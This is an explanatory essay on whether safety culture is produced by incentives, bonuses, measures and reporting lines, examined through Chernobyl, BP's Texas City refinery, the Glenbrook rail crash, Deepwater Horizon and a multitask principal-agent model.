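# Culture follows structure: how incentives and organizational design shape safety

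## What it means to say that culture follows structure

Safety culture is the shared practices, norms and beliefs that affect how a group handles danger. When a refinery explodes, or a hospital harms patients for years, investigators commonly find that the organization had a poor safety culture and recommend a better one. Critics of this approach argue that bonus schemes, performance measures, budgets and reporting lines produce most of the attitudes investigators observe, so anyone who wants different attitudes should change these formal arrangements and expect little from appeals to values. The dispute matters for any organization that runs something that can fail badly, including oil companies, airlines, space agencies, banks and now frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

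### From Chernobyl to a management term

The term "safety culture" came into wide use because of the explosion of a Soviet nuclear reactor at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Soviet scientists gave their account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna that August. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a body of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then used the term in its summary of the meeting to name what had been missing.

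The phrase "safety culture" had appeared in the press slightly earlier. In *Taming Prometheus*, a critique of the idea, the sociologist Silbey (2009) found no use of the phrase before 1980 and traced its first newspaper uses to the December 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. A spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed at the time to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and inspectors found hundreds of longstanding violations. The phrase still spread, with Silbey counting 570 references in the decade before 2000 and more than 2,250 from 2000 to 2007.

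INSAG launched the term "safety culture" but did not define it until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It defined the term as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", as much attention as their significance warrants. The group insisted that this meant structure as well as attitude. It split safety culture into a framework, which managers build, and the response of staff to that framework. For the framework, it asked for clear reporting lines, independent internal units that check safety work and report to senior management, and incentives that do not rest on output alone.

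In 1986 INSAG largely accepted the Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident, which put nearly all the blame on the operators. It had to revise that view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which reported that several supposed violations had broken no rule. The reactor's control rods also had a design fault. Lowering them from their highest position to shut the reactor down could at first speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core. Engineers had discovered this at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The Soviet regulator also lacked independence. INSAG still thought some of the operators' decisions were very bad and that the accident "flowed from deficient safety culture", but it now meant the culture of designers and regulators as well as operators.

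The dispute over culture and structure already arises in the Chernobyl accident, the case that gave safety culture its name. It is fair to ask what the term adds to an explanation of the accident. The regulator's lack of independence was a fault in reporting lines, and someone trying to prevent a repeat would surely begin with the regulator and the control rods. But some people knew about the flaw in the rods for three years and let the matter drop, and an organization chart does not obviously explain that.

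### Culture, climate and structure

Safety climate differs from safety culture and is the older idea. Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980, as Li, Goerlandt and colleagues note in *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* (2022). Climate is what members say in surveys about the priority their organization gives to safety. A maintenance crew can sincerely tell a surveyor that management puts safety first and still skip a valve check on the night shift because everyone skips it.

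Researchers often use "culture" and "climate" interchangeably. Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023), in *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*, report more than 51 definitions of safety culture and at least 220 surveys of culture or climate across industries. They also warn that questionnaires tend to pick up surface beliefs and miss the shared assumptions underneath. A study that correlates questionnaire scores with accident rates is therefore a study of climate, even if its title uses the word "culture".

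The 1991 definition makes safety the overriding priority. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who has studied industrial disasters, points out in his talk *The use and abuse of culture* (2018) that most organizations would then have no safety culture at all, because they are businesses. But people almost always speak of good and bad safety cultures. This neutral usage is more helpful, since an account of where cultures come from has to cover the bad ones too.

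Structure means an organization's formal arrangements: pay, performance measures, budgets, reporting lines, decision rights (who may approve or stop what) and sanctions. A structural lever is any of these that someone can deliberately change to make the organization safer. Written rules alone are a poor guide to structure, so an observer has to look at what an organization actually pays for and punishes. INSAG, for example, found that Soviet regulations seemed to contain many of the right requirements but that no one enforced them.

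It also matters which dangers a group pays attention to. Personal safety means preventing individual injuries such as slips, falls and burns, and companies usually measure it by injury rates. Process safety means preventing rare major accidents, such as explosions, by designing and maintaining equipment well and controlling hazards. A company can do well at the first and badly at the second, as BP did. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up under the former US Secretary of State James Baker. The panel found that BP had greatly improved its personal safety record in the preceding years. It also found, as Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, that the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that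 its process safety was acceptable.

Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. A site may record many minor injuries in a year and go decades without a major accident, so a manager who watches the injury figures gets frequent feedback about falls and almost none about explosion risk. The panel added that a long run without a process accident can make people complacent. A workforce can therefore have a strong safety culture about handrails and a weak one about pressure vessels, so advice to improve the safety culture is incomplete unless it specifies the hazard.

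### The thesis as Ted Baker puts it

Ted Baker's *Culture follows structure* (2026) is a recent and fairly pure statement of the structural view. Baker chairs the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient-safety failures in England, and was previously the country's Chief Inspector of Hospitals. Baker writes that the major inquiries into patient safety over the past thirty years have each called for cultural change, and that training, pledges and leadership programmes followed, but the same failures came back, sometimes in the same organizations.

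Baker's explanation is that culture is "an emergent property of the structural conditions in which people work". Staff who keep quiet about danger are adapting rationally to a place where speaking up achieves nothing or costs them something. The remedy Baker proposes is a safety management system that regulators make compulsory, as they do for airlines. It has four parts:

- a policy that names who on the board answers for safety
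- a process for finding and controlling risks before they do harm
- checks on whether the controls work
- the promotion of learning and honest reporting

Only the last is cultural, and Baker thinks hospitals have been asking it to do the work of the other three.

Thirty years of recurrence is decent evidence that the calls for cultural change achieved little, but weaker evidence for the remedy. Baker points to aviation, nuclear power and rail as industries that cut harm by building safety management into their formal structure, but they also got better machines over the same decades, and Baker offers no way to separate the two influences. The observation that the best hospitals had clear accountability comes from hundreds of visits, which gives it some weight, but it is still a correlation. Leaders who care about safety may have caused both the clear accountability and the good culture.

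Baker's own examples raise a more awkward problem for the thesis. English law already imposes a duty of candour on hospitals, hospitals have appointed "Freedom to Speak Up Guardians" to hear staff concerns, and the health service has pursued openness about outcomes for twenty-five years. Baker finds these formal arrangements insufficient because nobody secured the conditions that make honesty safe. That may well be right, but it means that some structural changes fail too, and a defender of the thesis has to explain which ones work and why.

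### Four claims that people run together

"Culture follows structure" can mean at least four things:

1. Structure causes culture.
2. Culture adds nothing to the explanation of safety for someone who already knows the structure.
3. Changing structure works better than exhortation.
4. Reformers should change structure first.

Baker asserts that structure causes culture, that it works better than exhortation, and that it should come first. The first two claims are about how organizations work, and the third is advice. Baker does not say that culture is redundant, and remarks that the culture of the people who receive audit data limits how useful the data are.

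An invented example shows how the advice to change structure can be good even though the claim that culture is redundant is false. Two roofing crews work for one company, under the same supervisor, and earn a bonus for each roof they finish early. In the first crew 20 per cent of the workers wear a safety harness, and in the second 40 per cent. The company puts up posters about harnesses, but the figures don't change. Then it scraps the bonus and sends home anyone who works without a harness, and the figures rise to 70 and 90 per cent. The structural change increased harness use when the posters had not. But the second crew stayed 20 points ahead under the same arrangements, because experienced workers in the first crew laugh at newcomers who wear a harness. Someone who knew only the structure could not have predicted that gap. Hopkins, who holds that structure creates culture, accepts that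 a new worker whose colleagues scoff at the harness will probably leave it off.

In its strong form, the claim that structure causes culture means that structure is the main cause. Evidence against this would be sites with the same pay, measures and sanctions whose practices stayed far apart for years, or a real change of structure that left shared habits unchanged. The test needs a deadline, because otherwise a defender of the claim can always ask for more time. Hopkins thinks culture begins to shift as soon as senior managers behave differently and consequences follow, and dismisses another speaker's estimate of five to seven years as nonsense.

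The claim that culture follows structure needs a definition of structure that excludes culture. Baker lists staff's belief that raising a concern would make a difference among the "structural features" of good hospitals, but a shared belief is part of culture. Counting it as structure makes the causal claim true by definition, so evidence can no longer test it.

The redundancy claim has a precise form. Write S for an organization's structure, C for its culture and P for probability. The claim is then that

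P(accident | S, C) = P(accident | S),

or in words, that learning about the culture does not change the estimate of the risk once the structure is on the table. This is much stronger than the causal claim. Structure could be the largest single cause of culture and still leave room for differences, as with the roofers, that change what happens. Evidence against redundancy would come from units with matched structures in which differences in culture predicted differences in accidents.

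In 1991 INSAG held that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically", which implies that such differences exist. Caroline Pike, an IAEA adviser quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, says that culture is powerful because it often affects behaviour unconsciously. Neither statement is data, and data are hard to get, because a survey that finds no effect may have measured only climate, while a study that finds one may have missed some piece of structure, such as the loss of a maintenance budget at one of the sites.

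Comparisons of interventions should settle whether structural change works better than exhortation. If hospitals that only trained and encouraged their staff reduced harm as much, for the same money, as hospitals that changed accountability or staffing, the claim would be doubtful. Ellis and colleagues cite studies in which team training and executive visits to wards improved patient safety without changing anyone's pay or authority. But training people in a skill is more than telling them to care, and the claim seems easiest to defend when "exhortation" means posters, pledges and values statements.

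Hopkins gives an opposing case. A few months before the Texas City explosion, BP ran workshops there that taught workers to notice and report weak signals of danger. The workers got good at it, but BP had set aside no extra resources to deal with the reports, so no one acted on them and the workers soon lost faith in the exercise. This single case fits the claim well, but it fits equally well with the idea that neither the training nor the resources would have worked alone.

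That possibility makes the advice about order a separate matter. If a reporting system needs both money to act on reports and staff who dare to write them, changing structure may be the more powerful step without having to come first. Evidence against "structure first" would be, for example, hospitals that received honest reports after spending a year building trust before they opened a reporting system, compared with hospitals that opened one immediately and received none. Baker describes a similar danger, that organizations expecting punishment for poor figures will manipulate them. Baker's answer is again structural, a legally protected space where staff can give honest accounts of failure. But staff have to believe in that protection before they will use it, and Baker gives no evidence on how long the belief takes to form.

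## How measurement, supervision and sanctions create shared attitudes

Companies that want a new culture usually run educational campaigns aimed at hearts and minds. In *Organising for Safety*, Hopkins argues that these seldom work because an organization's culture really comes from its structure. He qualifies this on the book's first page, in a sentence quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, where he writes that structure determines culture "to a large extent", which leaves room for other causes.

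### From outside pressure to private belief

Hopkins's argument amounts to a causal chain with five steps:

1. People outside the organization, such as customers, politicians, regulators and shareholders, press its leaders for some result.
2. Leaders build an apparatus to get that result, with staff who collect figures, supervisors who ask about them, and rewards and penalties.
3. People adjust what they do.
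4. The practice becomes a norm, which colleagues enforce on each other.
5. Beliefs shift to match what people now do.

The first three steps are ordinary incentives, and culture comes in at the fourth. Hopkins defines a group's culture as its collective practices, "the way we do things around here", and takes that phrase to imply that things ought to be done that way. When someone breaks a norm, others react. The rule about holding the handrail was part of the culture at one company's headquarters. Hopkins recalls walking downstairs there with a bag in each hand until a manager offered to take one so that Hopkins could hold the rail. Hopkins's university campus has signs requiring cyclists to dismount, but that rule isn't part of the culture, because cyclists ignore it and nothing happens to them.

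For the fifth step, *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* (Hopkins, 2014) draws on the social psychologist Leon Festinger, who held that people crave "internal consistency". People whose behaviour conflicts with their beliefs feel a tension called cognitive dissonance, which they can relieve by changing either one. If their employer has fixed the behaviour, they can only change the belief.

This step looks less reliable than the others. A person who complies to avoid a fine already has a good reason for complying, so there may be no tension to relieve. Many drivers brake for a speed camera and speed up again after it. In the same article, Hopkins seems unconcerned by this and writes that what people think is "neither here nor there" because leaders can control what they do. That reasoning works for handrail use, which a supervisor can watch, but less well when a worker has to stop and wonder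 whether an assumption is wrong, because no supervisor can see that happen.

### Culture as a description

Hopkins prefers to use "culture" to describe what a group does rather than to explain why one member did it. The BP refinery at Texas City was said to have a "culture of casual compliance", meaning that people followed procedures when they found it convenient. As a description, the phrase summarizes many separate lapses, and the next step is to ask why people behaved that way. Supervisors may have been absent, bonuses may have rewarded shortcuts, or the procedures may have been badly written, and a manager can do something about any of these. When people treat the phrase as an explanation, they tend to stop asking and blame the workers.

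This advice is about which explanations are useful. An explanation that doesn't help a manager can still be true, as in Hopkins's own example of the new worker and the harness.

### The Sydney railway

Hopkins's fullest example is punctuality on the railway around Sydney in the 1990s, where trains had to run within three minutes of the timetable. According to Hopkins, senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, after each peak, and many people's only job was to keep trains on time. A driver who arrived late had to explain the delay to a supervisor, and one driver described the questioning as intimidating. If the explanation did not satisfy the supervisor, a more senior manager took over. In extreme cases the railway fined the driver or suspended them for the day.

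On 2 December 1999, a commuter train ran into the back of the Indian Pacific, a long-distance tourist train, near Glenbrook in the Blue Mountains, killing seven passengers. The *Final Report* (2001) of the inquiry, led by acting judge Peter McInerney, found a "culture of on time running" where there should have been a culture of safety. The superintendents who oversaw signal boxes visited them only at peak hours and checked only punctuality. With one possible exception, they did not know how to operate a signal box, so they could have checked little else. The control room graded incidents by their effect on the timetable. When one driver refused to take out a train after water had dripped near live wiring in the cab, managers called the driver to headquarters to make a statement about refusing duty.

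McInerney's *Interim Report* (2000) reconstructs the crash. A power-supply fault had turned two successive signals red. The Indian Pacific got permission to pass the first, crept forward and stopped at the second. Before the commuter train reached the first signal, the train controller called its driver and said of that signal, "it's only an auto, so just trip past it". When the driver got there and asked for permission to pass, the signaller at Penrith believed the Indian Pacific was well clear and let the train through without checking where it was.

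The Glenbrook inquiry found that the train reached about 50 kilometres per hour, on track with a normal speed of 65, because the controller and signaller had led the driver to think the line was clear. Hopkins says in his talk that the driver was speeding to make up lost time, but the inquiry did not find this. The rules called for "extreme caution" after a red signal, but the driver was confused about what they required. Ladkin (2005), in *Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident*, points out that Hopkins's earlier diagram of the accident has no arrow from on-time running to the driver's speed, though Ladkin finds such a link plausible.

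The inquiry's version arguably suits Hopkins's thesis better. A controller who calls a driver unprompted during a signal failure to save a minute or two seems more likely to have adopted the goal of punctuality than a driver who speeds to avoid a fine, which shows only that penalties work. But on-time running is only one of the 23 causes and contributing factors McInerney listed. Another, which he thought might be the major cause, is that the signaller had no board showing trains on that stretch of line. Such a board could have prevented the crash regardless of what anyone believed about punctuality.

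Hopkins also blurs cause and effect by counting the twice-daily figures and the sanctions among the practices that made up the culture, and then saying that this system created the culture. The argument works only if figures, supervisors and fines count as structure, and culture means what staff did and believed in response.

The railway's breakup is better evidence that structure mattered. Until the government broke it up in 1996, the railway was a single body whose chief executive and general managers met every month to review all major incidents. Barry Camage, a former head of its operating rules, told the inquiry that the new organizations answered basically to themselves, and McInerney concluded that the breakup had destroyed the old safety culture. Camage had helped to run the old system and may have remembered it too favorably, but the breakup did come before the change in culture.

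Outside pressure, however, can apparently influence staff without going through systems that leaders have built. During the 2000 Olympic Games, staff ran the rail network with minimal disruption, which McInerney credited to their determination under international scrutiny, not to any new penalty or bonus. McInerney also thought that public criticism of late trains had reached employees of every kind.

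The same priorities have turned up elsewhere. After a derailment in the Bronx killed four passengers, the US rail regulator found that managers at Metro-North, a New York commuter railway, stressed punctuality to the detriment of safe operation (ISHN, *Metro-North values on-time performance over safe operations*, 2014). *Unachievable train timetables*, a confidential report to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes a schedule that left ten seconds to cover 0.774 kilometres, which would require an average of 279 kilometres per hour where the limit is 75. The reporter notes that after a disaster at Waterfall, south of Sydney, the railway added a minute to an eight-minute running time that may have encouraged drivers to speed.

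### The shipyard and the seat belt

Shell was about to have vessels built in a Korean shipyard and considered the death rate in Korean yards unacceptable. Its contract required that if anyone died, the senior manager in that area would lose their job immediately. The manager was dismissed after the first death, and by Hopkins's account safety in the yard changed at once. Hopkins concludes that companies can override a national culture if they really want to.

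This is an anecdote, with no accident figures and no second yard for comparison. Shell also supervised the contract closely, so at least two things changed together. One yard has so few deaths that a drop after a bad year may be luck, and managers who fear for their jobs have a reason to hide injuries. Hopkins cites a study by Mearns and Yule, which found that perceived management commitment and effective safety measures influenced behaviour and accident rates more than national values did. But perceived commitment is part of safety climate, and a company could earn it in many ways besides sacking people.

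The seat-belt example illustrates the last step, from behaviour to belief. Hopkins remembers when the few people who wore belts seemed fussy. Then many countries made belts compulsory and fined people who ignored the law. Drivers grumbled, got into the habit, and now mostly think belts are sensible. This too is an anecdote from memory, without surveys of opinion before and after the law. Crash statistics and publicity may also have persuaded people over the same years. A law needs some support to pass, so part of the change in belief may have come before the law.

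Both examples involve something easy to count. Attitudes toward rare disasters are harder to shape, because people learn from their own experience that shortcuts are safe. Hopkins's model is air traffic control, which measures how often aircraft come closer together than the required distance, even when they are far from colliding. Controllers treat each case as a serious failure, so they keep in mind a disaster that almost none of them has seen. But Hopkins also credits the stories they tell about the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, and recommends that oil companies tell such stories about their own accidents. Storytelling is a cultural method, and his recommending it suggests that measurement and sanctions are not enough.

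### Who joins and who stays

In Hopkins's chain, the same people stay and change their minds. Structure could also create shared attitudes by changing who works in the organization. Pay, promotion rules and working conditions affect who applies, whom the organization hires and who leaves, so a workforce may come to share an attitude even if few of its members changed their minds.

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described such a cycle as attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organizations that suit them, organizations pick applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Oh and Han (2018) derive a testable prediction from this model, that the variation in personality within an organization should gradually shrink. Earlier research gives some direct support to the idea that members grow alike. But people with similar personalities do not necessarily share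 an attitude to danger, and shrinking variation would not show that structure caused the sorting. Schneider offered the model as an alternative account, in which the people make the organization, including its structure. The model supports Hopkins's argument only if a formal arrangement, such as a promotion rule, decides who fits.

The Sydney railway provides slight evidence of this. Camage recalled that staff once had to study and pass examinations to be promoted, but that the railway later advertised signalling jobs to outsiders, who lacked the experience. The driver who refused the wet train paid a solicitor $3,000. Someone in that position has a reason to look for other work, while colleagues who keep quiet can stay, but it would be a guess to say that many drivers left for such reasons.

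Selection may also help explain why people disagree about how fast culture can change. A fine can alter behaviour the next day, but selection changes a workforce only as fast as people leave and are replaced. If a tenth of the staff leave each year at random, 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of the original workforce remains after five years. Hopkins expects change to begin as soon as managers face consequences. McInerney allowed three to five years for the railway, and Reason argues in *Achieving a safe culture* that safety cultures evolve gradually in response to local conditions, past events, leaders and the mood of the workforce.

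### Leaders, markets and regulators

The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein held that leaders create and change cultures, while managers and administrators live within them. Hopkins sees no conflict with the structural view, because Schein also held that leaders shape culture through what they systematically pay attention to, from what they notice and comment on to what they measure, control and reward. Leaders who want trains to run on time, for example, set up punctuality measures and fines for lateness.

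This answer covers only part of Schein's list, because measuring and rewarding are structural but noticing and commenting are not. If a chief executive opens every meeting by asking about near misses, staff may respond even though nobody's pay or reporting line has changed.

It also seems to move the cause back to the values of a few people at the top. Hopkins replies by asking where those values come from. Safety managers often say they are lucky to have a chief executive who is passionately committed to safety. Hopkins asks why so many chief executives are now, when their predecessors two generations ago apparently were not, and he doubts that executives have become more moral. More plausibly, the public and the courts have become less forgiving. The argument is good at explaining change over time but weaker at explaining differences between companies, since two firms that face the same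 regulator can have leaders who care about different things.

Incentives still have an effect even when they have causes of their own. If the shipyard story is true, signing Shell's contract presumably changed the consequences for the managers but not their values. But those earlier causes do affect who needs the advice. If markets and regulators determine leaders' priorities, urging a board to rewrite its bonus scheme is itself exhortation, and someone has to give the board a reason to listen. Hopkins therefore wants skilled, well-funded regulators who concentrate on major hazards, and thinks the United States lacks them.

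### Structure as a product of culture

Long's *Structure Does NOT Create Culture* reverses the thesis by calling any structure a subset of culture. The post is a polemic with little evidence, and its conclusion follows only from how it defines culture, which is no better than counting shared beliefs as structure. But the causal version of the objection, that people design structures using assumptions they already share, deserves an answer.

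The Sydney railway fits this version fairly well. Its managers thought that safety meant obeying the rule book, which ran to eight volumes. After an accident they asked which rule applied and whether staff had followed it, and if no rule fitted they amended one. This belief shaped the rules and investigations, and recruits then learned the belief from them. Hopkins's diagram, as Ladkin describes it, allows for influences like this. It traces the railway's cultures to public pressure, the breakup of 1996 and the long isolation of occupations such as drivers and signallers from each other. Only the breakup is plainly a change of structure. The diagram also shows a culture of blindness to risk arising from three other cultures, so even Hopkins treats culture as one of the causes of culture.

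Some researchers think that culture grows from the bottom up. If so, managers who try to manipulate it will probably fail, Glendon and Stanton note in *Perspectives on Safety Culture*, though they add that most organizations show elements of both bottom-up and top-down approaches. Hopkins responds that the origin of each practice has to be investigated, and imagines a site where workers always wear hard hats but never wear harnesses at heights, even though the rules require harnesses. Management probably created the first habit, while the second emerged from the group.

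That is a fair answer, but it means accepting that a group's habits can defeat a formal rule. Hudson goes further in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, arguing that even a thorough management system cannot guarantee sustained performance unless the culture supports it. A defender of structure can reply that neither the harness rule nor the sign for cyclists was enforced by inspections or penalties. This is probably often true, but someone has to check it in each case, because otherwise defenders could exclude any rule that fails from what they count as structure.

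## Bonuses and performance measures at oil companies

Oil companies are a good place to test whether pay and measurement shape behaviour, because two disasters made their bonus formulas public. The fuller record concerns BP's Texas City refinery and comes from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The report draws on budgets, emails and staff surveys from the years before the explosion. The Board interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

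### What Texas City paid for

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it after a maintenance shutdown. Flammable liquid ran through the relief valves into a vent drum and shot out of the drum's open stack, forming a vapour cloud that ignited near occupied trailers. Managers already knew that the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty. BP's policy called for replacing the vent drum with a flare, which burns off such releases, but budget pressure had weighed against the change several times.

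The refinery's staff bonus scheme, the Variable Pay Plan, based 50 per cent of the bonus on cost and 10 per cent on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the safety part depended entirely on the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year and excludes deaths. Managers also had performance contracts that affected their pay. In these, health, safety and environment together usually carried less than 20 per cent of the weight. The contracts counted deaths, days off work and vehicle accidents, but included no measure of process safety.

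A small process safety group at the refinery tracked whether staff had inspected equipment, tested relief valves and completed corrective actions on time. The figure for corrective actions counted toward bonuses until 2003, when BP dropped it from the formula. The completion rate for these actions fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent by 2004, against a target of 90 per cent. The process safety manager said the decline began when the formula changed.

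This is the closest thing to an experiment in the Texas City record, but it is a single comparison over two years in which budgets were tight and managers kept changing. The earlier figure may also overstate how well the old formula worked. Consultants warned that people at the refinery tended to tick boxes and then forget the hazard, so some of the actions that earned a bonus in 2002 may have been completed mainly on paper.

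In 2004 three workers died at the refinery, and a burst furnace pipe started a fire that caused $30 million in damage. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. But the site reported its lowest recordable injury rate ever, and executives raised its bonus scores. Shortly before the explosion, the head of the refinery thanked supervisors for safety work that helped "improve all of our payouts". According to the site's safety plan, dated 15 March 2005, someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

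In Hopkins's causal chain, people's beliefs eventually shift to match what they do, but this apparently had not happened at Texas City. In late 2004 consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The people closest to the equipment were intensely worried, and workers thought managers cared too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The consultants reported that managers watched individual injuries more closely because these counted for or against them while they were still in the job, whereas the results of skimping on maintenance might appear under a later manager.

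A campaign to make these workers take explosions seriously would therefore have promoted an attitude they already had. This supports the advice to change structure, but not the claim that beliefs come to match structure, because the workers still feared explosions after years of cost-cutting.

The refinery had the same lack of follow-up that ruined BP's workshops on weak signals. By the end of 2004, the site had completed only 33 per cent of the corrective actions from its process safety investigations. Workers told Telos that dangerous conditions they had pointed out persisted because "the unit cannot come down now".

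### Budgets and benchmarks

An internal BP analysis in 2002 linked the Texas City refinery's poor condition to earlier cuts in maintenance. Between 1992 and 1999, it found, fixed costs fell by 52 per cent and maintenance spending by 41 per cent. Much of this happened under Amoco, which owned the refinery until merging with BP, so BP's bonus formula cannot explain all of it. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut cash costs by a quarter from their 1998 level. Texas City came close to the target by cutting inspection staff, fire drills and training courses, among other things. The head of another BP refinery thought the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full, which suggests that managers under the same order and the same kind of contract still had some choice.

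Benchmarking by Solomon Associates added to the pressure. The firm compares refineries on operating cost, staffing and efficiency, but not on process safety. In 2004 the firm ranked Texas City 79th out of 82 American refineries for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is fit to run. It also found that the refinery spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. Neglect probably explains both findings, because neglected equipment is expensive to keep running. Maintenance spending had risen by 33 per cent in 2003 and 2004, and much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Managers set a goal of closing the spending gap with a 25 per cent cut.

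BP's refining executives asked for another 25 per cent cut to the 2005 budget of a refinery that had just earned more than $1 billion, the most of any in BP. The head of the refinery objected and won back less than half of the cut.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel concluded that BP had not always provided the resources that process safety needed at its American refineries. The panel did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had deliberately withheld money to cut costs. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, however, found that budget cuts had impaired training, staffing and the condition of the equipment.

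After a series of accidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland, the company's own task force blamed a focus on short-term cost reduction and noted that the indicators in performance contracts had reinforced it. Britain's safety regulator concluded that BP needed separate indicators for process safety. BP's leaders passed the lessons on to their business units but did not make sure that anyone changed the contracts. Evidently, a company can know that its incentives are at fault and still not change them, at least when the people who would have to change them have cost targets of their own.

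### Safety bonuses after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from the contractor Transocean. Eleven workers died. Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day of work.

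Hopkins describes drilling as an industry focused on speed, measured in feet per day, with bonuses and supervisors both adding to the pressure. About a month before the blowout, the crew took some 30 minutes to recognize a kick, a temporary loss of control over the well. The delay was a warning about their ability to recognize kicks, which they would soon need. Injury figures could not reflect that warning, because a kick injures no one unless it gets out of hand.

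The following spring Transocean told investors that despite the deaths it had achieved "an exemplary statistical safety record" in 2010, its best year for safety. According to The Nation's *Bonuses for Bosses at Killer Corporations?*, safety made up a quarter of the formula for executive bonuses, and financial factors, such as new rig contracts, made up the rest. The article gives the chief executive's safety bonus as $374,000, though this appears to have been the whole bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety portion of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

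Transocean's statistics may well have been accurate. A company with 18,000 full-time workers and 0.8 recordable injuries per 100 of them would have 144 injuries a year. If 11 workers died in an explosion and the company counted each death the same as a cut hand, the rate would rise by only about 0.06. A dozen fewer injuries from slips and falls elsewhere would more than offset that increase. A company that ties bonuses to such a rate can therefore reward executives in the year of a disaster without anyone breaking the scheme's rules.

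### Why people neglect what nobody rewards

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem of a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure more easily than others. Rewarding one task makes the worker do more of it and discourages work on the others, because time spent on them could have earned the reward.

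A simple version of the model shows how this happens. Suppose a maintenance supervisor spends *c* hours a week on cutting costs and *s* hours on inspections. An hour of each brings a reward of *r*ₛ for inspections and *r*꜀ for cutting costs, which can include money, praise or the satisfaction of doing a job properly. The work also has a personal cost to the supervisor, in fatigue and lost time, of

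½(*c*² + *s*²) + γ*cs*.

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the tasks compete for the same energy. They do not compete at all when γ = 0, and they are perfectly interchangeable when γ = 1, so that only the total number of hours matters.

A supervisor who does no inspections will go on cutting costs until another hour is no longer worthwhile, which happens when *c* = *r*꜀. At that point, starting on inspections has a personal cost of γ*r*꜀ per hour. The supervisor will therefore do some inspections only if

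*r*ₛ > γ*r*꜀.

If the tasks are perfectly interchangeable, inspections have to be at least as rewarding as cutting costs or they get no time at all.

With γ at 0.8 and no bonus, the supervisor spends about 2.8 hours on each task, because pride in the work makes each worth 5 points an hour. The company then introduces a bonus for savings that adds another 5 points an hour, making cost-cutting worth 10. The supervisor would now do inspections only if they were worth more than 8 points an hour. They are still worth 5, so the supervisor drops them and spends 10 hours cutting costs. The supervisor's total hours have nearly doubled, which may look like a success, but inspections have stopped even though the supervisor cares about explosions as much as before.

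A small safety bonus would not help. With an extra 2 points an hour, inspections would be worth 7, and the supervisor would still do none. The company has to add more than 3 points or shrink the bonus for savings. If cutting costs is worth less than 6.25 points an hour, the supervisor will resume inspections even without a safety bonus. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an employer cannot measure an essential task, the best contract may be a flat wage, with no bonus even for easily measured tasks.

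In this model, the reward for a task is how much an extra hour of work on it adds to the bonus, not its percentage in BP's bonus formula. An hour spent preventing falls may have lowered the injury rate more than an hour spent saving money lowered the refinery's costs. That might explain why injuries got so much attention for a weight of only 10 per cent, while inspections, which added nothing to the bonus, got less.

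The model also makes it harder to blame the bonus scheme. With more than a thousand employees at the refinery, one operator's extra hour would hardly have changed any site-wide figure, so the money should have had little effect on operators. The scheme could have worked mainly through managers, who decided on budgets and staffing and had their own contracts. People may also respond to a bonus for reasons other than the money.

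### What managers say about their bonuses

In *Do incentives work?*, Maslen and Hopkins (2014) studied how far incentives motivated senior managers in their daily decisions at 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining. They interviewed managers, observed them and read company documents. The idea that money might sway a decision about safety caused discomfort, but Maslen and Hopkins concluded that incentives did influence priorities and behaviour, because bonuses appeal to more than economic self-interest. People also want approval and recognition for their contribution, and reaching a target that the company rewards brings both.

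This would explain how a small or diluted bonus can have a large effect. But interviews are weak evidence about motives, especially on a subject that makes people uncomfortable. A manager may understate the money's influence out of embarrassment, or may not know what led to a decision. The study's methods also cannot show that any bonus scheme prevented an accident.

Maslen and Hopkins report that companies have historically left indicators of major-accident risk out of their bonuses. They argue that if companies keep using incentives for financial performance, they must also use them for preventing major accidents. The multitask model supports this advice, but it also implies that companies could weaken the financial bonus instead.

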